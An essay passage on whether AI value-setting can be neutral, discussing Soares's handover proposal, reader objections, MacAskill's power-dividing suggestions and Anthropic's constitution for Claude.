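Neutrality is a practical question for writers on AI, because they expect that a few people may have to decide what a very powerful system will do. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) thinks that a small group might have to use such a system to prevent a catastrophe, but that it should use the system only for that. He says the group should then hand the larger questions to a process that allows moral growth, without locking in its own opinions or those of any government. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent.

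Soares expects this handover to be fairly easy compared with building an AI system that does what its makers intend. He tells those who worry about delay that the reflection could be short if AI systems or digital copies of people did much of the thinking.

One reader objected in the comments that no process is neutral. The designers have to decide whose wishes to count and how to predict what people would want if they knew more, and different methods would give different results. The reader did not consider this a disaster, and thought people should pick a good method and admit that it will reflect their own values. Another commenter replied that people would probably agree about matters such as slavery, and that individuals could make their own choices on much of the rest. That hope is reasonable for differences of taste, but less reassuring for the mother and son, because they disagree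 about who should decide.

MacAskill's suggestions in *How to Make the Future Better* are more political. He wants to prevent any leader from using AI to seize power, for example by requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and having the armed forces buy from several suppliers. He also wants countries to delay claiming resources in space, since whoever took them first could outgrow everyone else without fighting. Keeping power divided in these ways would make it harder for anyone to impose a single set of values.

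Companies that build AI systems already have to choose values for them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character the company wants its model Claude to have. They want Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. They also call for extreme caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back later, and would rather avoid such decisions for now. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions, and that the document does not fully fit some of its specialised models.

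This approach resembles viatopia more than Nozick's framework, because it relies on one set of ground rules meant to suit everyone. A rule of acting in broadly acceptable ways is still a moral position, and some believers would rather have an adviser who shared their faith. The choice is not permanent, because the company can revise the document. But the model's users do not decide when it changes, and in the meantime a great many of them are taking advice from the same character.
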